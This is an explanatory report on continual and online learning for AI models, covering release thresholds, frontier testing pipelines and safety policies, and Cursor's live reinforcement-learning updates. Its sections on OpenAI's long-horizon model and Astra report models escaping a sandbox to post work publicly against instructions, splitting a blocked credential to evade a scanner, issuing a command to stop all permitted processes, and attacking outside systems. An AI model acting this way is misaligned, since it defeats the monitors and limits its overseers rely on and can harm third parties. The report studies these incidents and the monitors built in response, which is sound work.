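Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) reach a similar conclusion on statistical grounds in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. A system in use keeps meeting rare cases that its training data lacked, and conditions keep changing after data collection ends, so a larger training set cannot close the gap between training and use.

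These arguments show that training is never complete, but they don't show that incomplete training is useless. People pay for coding assistants with frozen weights, for example. Javed accepts any amount of pre-training and objects only that learning stops afterwards. Sutton even expects the initial training to shrink, because developers could copy an experienced agent and let the copy keep learning.

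Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is more concerned with how fast the remaining learning can go. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, he argued that an agent that books travel can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations, on real tasks. Developers then have to wait for the cases to turn up. Cotra added, in a summary that Narayanan called mostly correct, that people may not want to be "guinea pigs" while the system's bugs are being worked out.

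Cotra suspected that developers might get around this. Ten million practice runs on video games might teach a system so much about learning that it needed only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view, as would developers building any real-world skill, from driving to wedding planning, mostly in a laboratory. They spoke in April 2025, and models have since become much better at operating computers. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in about 15 months. These models had frozen weights, so their progress is some evidence for Cotra's view. But Narayanan's claim is about the exceptions that come up in a real firm, and a benchmark doesn't measure how reliably an agent handles them.

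Dupoux and colleagues look for the cause in how researchers have divided up learning. They distinguish learning by observation (System A) from learning by action (System B). Between 6 and 12 months, babies get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of others, largely by listening. They learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over. Learning by observation makes good use of large amounts of data, but causes are hard to tell from coincidences, and the learner has no way to choose what to look at next. Learning by action can reveal causes and lead to new solutions, but it usually takes very many attempts.

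Children constantly switch between learning by observing and learning by acting. For a language model, engineers schedule a long period of observation (pre-training), then a separate period of action (reinforcement learning), and then end the training. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that learning stops at release because people outside the system were running it. They propose a built-in controller, System M, which would monitor signals such as surprise and uncertainty to determine when the system should observe, act or review old memories.

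Someone has to create that controller, and the proposal is to copy evolution. In simplified form, developers would search for the starting design φ that leads to the best life:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\ B_0{:}B_K)\quad\text{where}\quad (A_{i+1},B_{i+1})=\mathrm{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,\mathrm{Env})$$

The design φ sets the controller M and the initial state of both learning systems. The agent lives through K updates in an environment Env, and the score 𝓛 measures how well it did over its whole life (lower is better). Each life gives the search only one data point, so the search needs millions of simulated lives. If each took 140 days, Byrnes's estimate for one human-like upbringing, a million run one after another would take more than 380,000 years. Simpler agents, faster simulators and many parallel runs would shorten this enormously, but Dupoux and colleagues still consider broad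 autonomous learners "probably decades away".

Dupoux and colleagues' plan for learning on the job calls for far more preparation than any of the others, although developers would need to do most of it only once. It also relies on simulated worlds, which Sutton dismisses as tiny compared with the real one. That objection is weaker here than against ordinary simulated training, because the simulated lives mainly have to teach the agent how to learn, and it can correct false beliefs about the world later. Dupoux and colleagues also acknowledge that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to its intended goals.

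### The case for leaving the weights alone

Many developers think they can avoid most of this by giving a frozen model better information. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing the model's context.

Amodei argues that broad training plus learning within the context may be enough to produce most of the economic value, and that learning on the job would add to it. As evidence, he said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have bigger complaints than the model's lack of a year's experience at their company. Patel answered with a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei said the productivity gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He has an obvious interest in the answer because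 his company sells models whose weights are fixed at release, and the study measured tools that are now well out of date.

Others doubt that a lack of learning holds the models back. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that the ability Patel describes doesn't matter for AI's current course. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, wrote in reply to Patel's essay that the coding agents of mid-2025 did worse than a person with three hours to spend because they were poor at acting as agents or got confused. He thought ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve the podcast tasks Patel complained about, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

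How much context a job would need depends on what the system has to remember. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a recording of a computer screen, at two images a second, takes a million tokens for about half an hour. At that rate, six months of 40-hour weeks would take about 1.9 billion tokens. If a written record of what a worker reads and thinks is enough, six months would take about 13 million, based on Epoch AI's allowance of 100,000 tokens a day. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts one million tokens, so it would need a context about 13 times as long to hold the written record and about 1,900 times as long to hold the screen recording.

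Epoch AI reported that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year, a pace that would close the smaller gap within a year, but those of the leading products have grown more slowly. Google held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that accepted ten million tokens because it cost too much to run. Models also lose track of long tasks. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, some models began to lose large sums long before their context was full. Epoch AI suggests that a model could reorganise its records while idle, or store them in a denser form than text.

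Patel thinks written notes lose too much. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and leaves the next one only written instructions to play from. He had also seen Claude Code undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raises the deeper objection that a model reasoning from its context can choose only among ideas it can already represent. If the right idea is not among them, a longer context won't help.

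That would be a serious limit for original science, but it matters less in an office, where a newcomer mostly lacks facts, preferences and the reasons for past decisions. Kimi K3's gains from full records of earlier games also show that a frozen model can improve a good deal through notes alone. For well-documented work, the advocates of memory have the better case, and a system that only has to read the records needs little time to learn the job.

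### How many errors a release can afford

Any system that starts work before it has learned the job will make mistakes, and Narayanan pointed out that some do much more harm than others. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a flawed draft does less damage than a wrong purchase.

A simple calculation turns this into a threshold for release. Suppose a correctly completed task is worth 1, and an error leaves the customer 20 worse off than a correct result would have. If a share p of tasks goes wrong, the average task is worth 1 − 20p, which is positive when p is below 5%. Now suppose a person reviews every task at a cost of 0.3, and finds and repairs 90% of the errors. Only a tenth of the errors get through, so the average is 1 − 0.3 − 2p, and release pays up to an error rate of 35%. In general the limit is

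$$p^{*}=\frac{v-r}{(1-c)\,L}$$

where v is the value of a correct task, r the cost of review, c the share of errors that the reviewer repairs, and L the loss from an error that gets through.

| Error rate | Average value without review | Average value with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 20% | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 35% | −6.00 | 0 |

Review can greatly shorten the wait before release by making a higher error rate acceptable. A system that starts with an error rate of 40% and halves it every month takes three months to reach 5%, but only about six days to reach 35%.

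The higher limit depends heavily on the reviewer. If the reviewer throws out bad work instead of repairing it, the limit drops to about 24%. If the reviewer repairs only 70% of errors, it drops to about 12%. A reviewer who sees mostly good work may well start to skim. A firm whose staff already do the task well should also compare the system with them rather than with leaving the work undone.

An average measured in a trial can leave out rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 causes a loss of 20,000, that adds 2 to the average cost per task, twice what a correct task is worth. Yet a trial of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. The calculation also leaves out losses to people other than the firm and its customer. If each error costs them a further 80, the error limit for release without review should be 1%, but a firm that counts only its customer's losses would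 still release at 5%.

However, the system also learns from its work, which favors earlier release. At an error rate of 8%, without review, each task loses 0.6 on average. If 10,000 such tasks bring the rate down to 3%, every later task gains 0.4, and another 15,000 tasks recover the early loss of 6,000. A developer could therefore have a sound financial reason to release a system too early, while its first customers bear the losses and later ones benefit. Learning by trial and error makes the first customers' losses worse, because the system has to try things that may fail.

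### What has to come before release

These arguments support long general training, which Javed accepts, Amodei relies on, and Dupoux and colleagues would make far longer. But none of them shows that a system must spend a long time learning its particular job before release. Learning the job depends on the workplace, so more months in a laboratory would not provide it. Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company take about six months to become worth their cost, and they spend those months at work, with colleagues checking what they do.

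The evidence for these views is thin. It consists mostly of forecasts and analogies, several from people whose companies are based on their answer, and nobody in the debate has measured how much less a system would need to learn on the job if it were trained more before release.

A developer must still take the time to find out how often the system fails. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, testers need about 60 typical tasks in a row without an error. They need about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 tasks. Testing might take an afternoon for a tool that drafts emails, but it could take months or years for a system that moves money or treats patients.

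## The standard pipeline: train, freeze, test, release, replace

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, do most of their testing after training and before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and release into three stages. In the research stage, the model trains and works in closed-off environments; in internal deployment, employees use it for practical work; and in external deployment, the company releases it to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

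### How long each step takes

Developers publish few figures for the individual steps.

| Step | What happens | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The network learns to predict text | Not stated for GPT-6 Astra |
| Reinforcement learning | The model practises scored tasks | Not stated for a full run |
| Freezing | The developer stops training and saves a checkpoint | No appreciable time |
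| Internal use | Employees give the model real work | Several weeks so far for one OpenAI model in July 2026, after a pause of unstated length |
| Safety tests | Staff and outsiders look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour | 25 days from OpenAI's first public warning about Astra's hacking abilities to its final rating |
| Staged release | Selected users get access before the public | Open-ended for Google's Gemini 4 Argon when Google announced it |
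| Feedback | The developer collects ratings, complaints and records of failures | As long as people use the version |
| Replacement | A new version takes over | No fixed interval |

Going by Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff and release date, Anthropic took roughly 4 to 5.5 months to go from the last training data to a released product. The dates don't show how much of that time it spent on training, testing and waiting.

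The steps also overlap. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra a few days before it released Astra. Some safety checks now come before training ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in other high-risk industries, though it acknowledged that rigorous ones would be hard to build for AI.

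Release has also become gradual. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), withheld it from the public for the time being. The Slovenian news site 24ur reports in *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* that the US government would get access first and that Google would collect testers' feedback before a wider release. Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations.

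### What freezing buys

Freezing means that people use the same weights that testers examined, or nearly the same ones. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that xAI ran all its reported tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", which leaves room for small changes between test and release. xAI also adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters to the version it sells to programmers. These affect what users see, so a developer can change a product's behaviour without changing its weights.

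Fixed versions also let developers trace a fault. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking exercises and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to test whether the models would attack these instead of doing the exercise. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off for both. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Because both models' weights were fixed, OpenAI can attribute the difference to the newer version.

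Finally, a developer that has kept an old checkpoint can go back to it when a new one misbehaves. But restoring the weights doesn't reproduce every past action. When OpenAI put a model back into situations where it had misbehaved, the model didn't always misbehave in the same way, partly because its choices involve chance and partly because the engineers couldn't recreate the situations exactly. Even with a frozen model, testers need many runs to estimate how often something goes wrong.

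### What freezing costs

How stale a frozen model's knowledge gets depends on the release schedule. Suppose a developer releases a new version every I months, and the training data for each version end d months before its release. The average age of the model's newest knowledge, over the time people use it, is then

$$\bar{a}=d+\frac{I}{2}$$

If each version is released 4.5 months after it stops learning, close to the lag for Fable 5.2, and is replaced after four months, its knowledge is 6.5 months old on average while in use and 8.5 months old just before replacement.

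The same formula gives the average wait for a correction, because a correction waits an average of half an interval for the next version's data collection to close, and then d months for the release. A programmer who points out an outdated command in early January could expect a better answer in mid-July, if the developer uses her correction at all. Feedback may take effect sooner, because developers can add it late in training.

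Releasing more often reduces only the second term. Even with a new version every month, the average would still be five months, so a developer who wants a much more up-to-date model has to shorten training and testing or let the model learn while people use it.

### The model OpenAI took back from its staff

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI let some employees use a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that led the company to pause internal use of the model.

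In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, a closed-off environment, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness after about an hour and submitted the work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

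In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. A safeguard that judges one action at a time can miss such a plan because each step may look acceptable.

The length of the work mattered in both cases. A half-hour test of the contest task would probably have ended with the model still inside its sandbox. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. A model can therefore drift from its instructions within one long session even if its weights don't change. A system that also changed its weights would have a second source of drift.

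Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. In the replays, this monitor and the other safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. That rating seems generous for one case, in which the model issued a command to stop every process it was permitted to stop on a machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

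By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious evasion of the safeguards. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from this without knowing the number of sessions. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that developers should release models in stages. This conclusion suits a company that wants to put its models to use, but the incidents support it. They also show that limited internal use can have public effects, since the contest entry left the company within an hour.

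### When a changed model needs new tests

Early company safety policies called for new tests after a set growth in computation or a set number of months, which proved awkward in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy history that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic had also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" in the policy, a safety margin for growth in the size of training runs, but admitted that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its methods.

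Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the calendar now applies to Risk Reports, which cover all publicly available models and some riskier internal ones and appear every three to six months. Two events call for a separate analysis in between:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
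- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through serious misbehaviour or by automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its rules on what a model can do. Models at the High level must have safeguards in place before release, and those at the Critical level must also have them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders. The companion *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computation thresholds used in laws. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models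 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model would need extra protection. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies such levels to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes independent outside testing for the first three.

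Rules based on capability make more sense than rules based on computation, because two models that took equal computation to train can differ greatly in what they can do. But capability rules still fit separate releases better than continuous change. Suppose a model improves by 0.2 points on some test every day. No single update would look significant, but after 180 days the model would be 36 points better. Anthropic's wording can deal with this because the comparison is between a public model and those already analysed, rather than the previous day's version, but only if someone keeps making that comparison.

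A model can also become less safe without becoming more capable, for example if it stops refusing dangerous requests. In that case, Anthropic's rule for public models would not require a separate analysis, and the next Risk Report might be months away. A system that learns in use would need an update gate, a test that each new checkpoint has to pass.

The companies can also change these rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In version 3.0, it dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judged on balance that being honest about such limits was better than making promises the company wouldn't keep.

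### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the Critical level works in practice. The background was an incident in July 2026 in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
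| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Announced stricter controls and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the first warning to tests from the previous few days and to experts' assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

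The final rating required more evidence. One way a model can qualify as Critical is by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Astra might have seen some of these in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. While solving it, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a web browser and took control of the host computer.

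OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. By the end, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore added filters and monitoring outside the model, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

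OpenAI had only 27 days between the first warning and the start of the release to measure a new danger, build defences and test them, though some work on the defences had begun earlier, after the Hugging Face incident. Whether that was enough time depends mostly on how hard the testers tried to break the defences, which can't be judged from the timetable.

### Whether testing periods have grown

The evidence that tests became shorter comes mostly from 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* refers to reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's work on these risks, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that, in the same period, Google published its safety report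 weeks after releasing the model. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were short, but it meant outsiders couldn't check them before the public started using the model.

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that safety and security requirements slowed AI development. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in September an agent in training got around the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. In November OpenAI said that its requirements were slowing releases, and that it was holding back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

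Outside testers have gained time too. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that laboratories share models for review up to 30 days before release. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The assessors are also studying training and internal use in general, so no particular model has to complete four months of testing before release.

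The change is uneven. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August, when OpenAI had paused some of its training, that its own most capable models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in a report it had written. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and speed before safety.

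OpenAI's reviews probably became shorter up to 2025, and its releases have slowed since July 2026, largely in response to incidents. None of these accounts gives how long testing took for two successive models, so the size of either change is unknown. The length of a pause is also a poor measure of testing, because engineers may spend that time repairing security systems.

Automation can shorten some tests far more than others. A developer can run thousands of short questions through a model at once, but testing how a model behaves when it works alone for a week takes a week, however many copies run in parallel. A developer that replaces its model every few hours can't test each version this way before release.

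## Updating a model from live use every few hours

The code editor Cursor is the closest working example of online learning, which means updating a system from live data while people use it, in a language-model product. Cursor has done this with two models, Tab and Composer. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as she types, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that carries out written requests by reading files, editing them and running commands.

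### One cycle

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor produces a new version of Composer:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to its users.
2. The editor records how users respond to the model's work.
3. Software turns these interactions, which amount to billions of tokens, into rewards.
4. A training step adjusts all the model's weights in the direction that the rewards favour.
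5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to see whether it has become significantly worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which limits what the update gate in step 5 can cover. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main test suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. Smaller suites check, for example, whether the model leaves the code unchanged when a user has only asked a question.

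Deployment has to be fast too. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, but a single training step changes them so little that the differences compress to a few gigabytes, and Cursor sends only the differences. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied part of the infrastructure, said the servers pause for about 30 seconds to swap the weights.

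Cursor learns from live use because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that simulates users introduces its own errors. But live use can't replace the earlier training, and Dzhulgakov called the live stage the "cherry on top". Cassano explained that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, by training it on a large amount of additional code and then on simulated tasks.

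### Why Tab stays silent below 25%

A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want distracts her, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post with two co-authors, gave a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

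$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15. If the chance is only 10%, the average reward is −0.15, and the model does better by showing nothing. A model that maximises its reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it is more than 25% likely to be accepted. More generally, a reward of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one sets the threshold at c.

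Choosing 25% means one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. This is the company's judgement about how much distraction a good suggestion is worth. Some programmers would surely choose a different figure, but they all use the same model. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code.

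In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a separate small model to decide which suggestions to show. The model scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to produce fewer bad suggestions, so the decision could draw on everything Tab had learned about code.

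### The policy gradient

To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses the policy gradient, a standard formula in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s),\;a\sim\pi(a\mid s,\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\cdot R(s,a)\big]$$

- θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them.
- s is the state, here the code in front of the user, and P(s) describes how often each state comes up.
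- a is the action, which is either a particular suggestion or none.
- π(a | s, θ) is the policy, meaning the probability that the model takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that action.
- ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- 𝔼 is an average over the states that come up and the actions that the model chooses in them.

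For each recorded action, the trainer calculates which change in the weights would make that action more likely. It multiplies this change by the reward, which depends on whether the user accepted the suggestion but not on why, and averages the results. Suppose Tab shows a certain suggestion ten times and users accept it four times. The four acceptances contribute 3 (4 × 0.75) towards showing it more often, and the six rejections contribute 1.5 (6 × 0.25) towards showing it less often, so Tab will show it more often. With only one acceptance in ten, the contributions are 0.75 and 2.25, so Tab will show it less often.

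The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the same version of the model that the trainer is updating. Suppose Tab often suggests the standard library's date function, users keep rejecting it, and an update makes Tab suggest the team's date module instead. The old records contain hardly any reactions to the new suggestion, so training on those records again would mostly push the model further away from the old suggestion, which it has almost stopped making. Cursor has to show users the new suggestion to find out what they think of it, so every training step has to wait for a deployment.

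Engineers can correct for the mismatch by weighting old records differently, but the correction becomes less reliable as the versions differ more. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data makes the model more likely to carry a habit past the point where it helps.

Staying on-policy wastes computing time. Cassano said that Cursor's chips sit idle for much of each live cycle. In simulated training, Cursor keeps them busy by letting practice and updates overlap, and accepts slightly out-of-date data. Dzhulgakov said that simulation also lets the model try one task 16 or 128 times, so the trainer can compare the attempts. A real request produces only one attempt, so when it succeeds, the trainer can't easily tell whether the model did well or the task was easy. This makes the live signal noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of data.

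### The reported gains

| | Tab, September 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Amount of use | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
| Reported change | 21% fewer suggestions; 28% higher accept rate | Edits that stay in the code, +2.28%; dissatisfied follow-up messages, −3.13%; waiting time, −10.3% |

If Tab's 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions rises by only about 1%, because the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and users accept them 1.28 times as often. The benefit is that users reject fewer suggestions. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 before, the new model would make 79, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Programmers would get about the same amount of help with 30% fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward was meant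 to achieve.

The Composer figures come from A/B tests that Cursor ran on Composer 1.5, in which some users got the old version and others the new one. The improvements are small. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to just under 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so readers can't judge how much of the change is due to chance.

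All these figures come from Cursor itself. The closest thing to an outside check is *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) by RLinf, the team behind an open training system. They rebuilt the Tab method around a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training raised the model's average score on 1,000 test examples from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a much larger model in the same family. But RLinf didn't have enough real users, so another language model judged the suggestions during training, and that judge also gave the test scores. The experiment shows that training on one response per request can raise a small model's scores from such a judge, but it doesn't test Cursor's claims about programmers.

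Two later announcements from Cursor include no newer results from the live-update loop, though the company may still run it. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, and *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, attribute the gains in those models to more training before release and don't mention live updates. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which bought it for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

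### Advertisements and short videos

Advertising systems learned online long before language models became products. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google used to estimate how likely a person was to click on an advertisement next to search results. The system made many billions of predictions a day and updated its weights quickly as people clicked or didn't.

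The model was much simpler than a language model. It described each case by a list of features x, such as words in the search and in the advertisement, and had one weight for each. In its basic form, the prediction and the update are

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(p-y)\,x$$

where w is the list of weights, y is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance of a click. If the person clicks, the weights of the features present rise in proportion to 0.98, and if she doesn't, they fall in proportion to 0.02. When 2% of people really do click, these changes cancel out on average and the model stays where it is.

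Each training example has only a few hundred features out of billions, so each update changes very few weights. Google also gave each weight its own learning rate, so the weight for a rare word could change a lot after a few clicks, while the weight for a common word, with much more evidence behind it, changed slowly. McMahan and colleagues report that using separate learning rates reduced their measure of ranking error by 11.2%, when they considered even 1% a large gain.

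ByteDance, which owns TikTok, updates part of its recommendation and advertising system even more often. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system trains first on stored data and then keeps learning from live data. The numbers that describe individual users and items reach the live system about once a minute. The weights of the shared neural network change more slowly, so ByteDance updates them only once a day, when few people are online. The minute-by-minute learning therefore mostly concerns what particular people like and doesn't change the shared network, whereas each Composer update changes all the shared weights.

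Liu and colleagues simulated online learning on a public set of advertising data to measure the effect of updating a model more often. They scored the model by the chance, in per cent, that it ranks a randomly chosen advertisement that someone clicked above one that nobody did. The model scored about 79.4 without online learning, 79.66 when updated every five hours, 79.78 every hour and 79.80 every half hour. They conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but in this test updating every five hours was enough to get most of the gain. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online learning improved the score by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the live gain was so much larger.

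These systems could learn online because feedback came quickly, single errors did little harm and the range of outputs was narrow. Most clicks come within moments. Purchases can take days, so ByteDance stores the details of each case until the outcome is known. A poor recommendation, taken on its own, does little harm because the viewer can swipe past it. About every ten days, a server failure makes ByteDance lose a day's learning about some 15,000 of 15 million users, which it accepts because preventing the loss would cost more. The Google model outputs only a probability, which an auction combines with advertisers' bids to decide what people see. A bad update can therefore produce a wrong number but not a new kind of action.

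### An agent that works for hours

Tab meets the same conditions fairly well. The programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, a bad one wastes only a moment of her time, and each suggestion is a short edit that does nothing until she accepts it. Composer meets the conditions less well, and an agent that works alone for hours would meet them even less well.

In March 2026, users usually responded within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to return to the user only every few hours. They pointed out that each response would then be more informative, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten its update cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it as tasks grew.

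It also becomes harder to tell which decision earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. In a simple model, a task's result is the sum of n equally important, independent decisions. The correlation between any one decision and the result is then 1/√n, so the number of tasks needed to detect that decision's effect grows in proportion to n. A task with 500 decisions needs ten times as many examples as one with 50. If each example also takes ten times as long, the same number of users will need a hundred times as long to supply enough of them.

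While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found a way to correct a single mistake among hundreds of actions. When the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the trainer inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens, and training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it had with the hint. But someone or something has to find the mistake first, and a user who returns after six hours and says the result is wrong hasn't shown where the mistake was.

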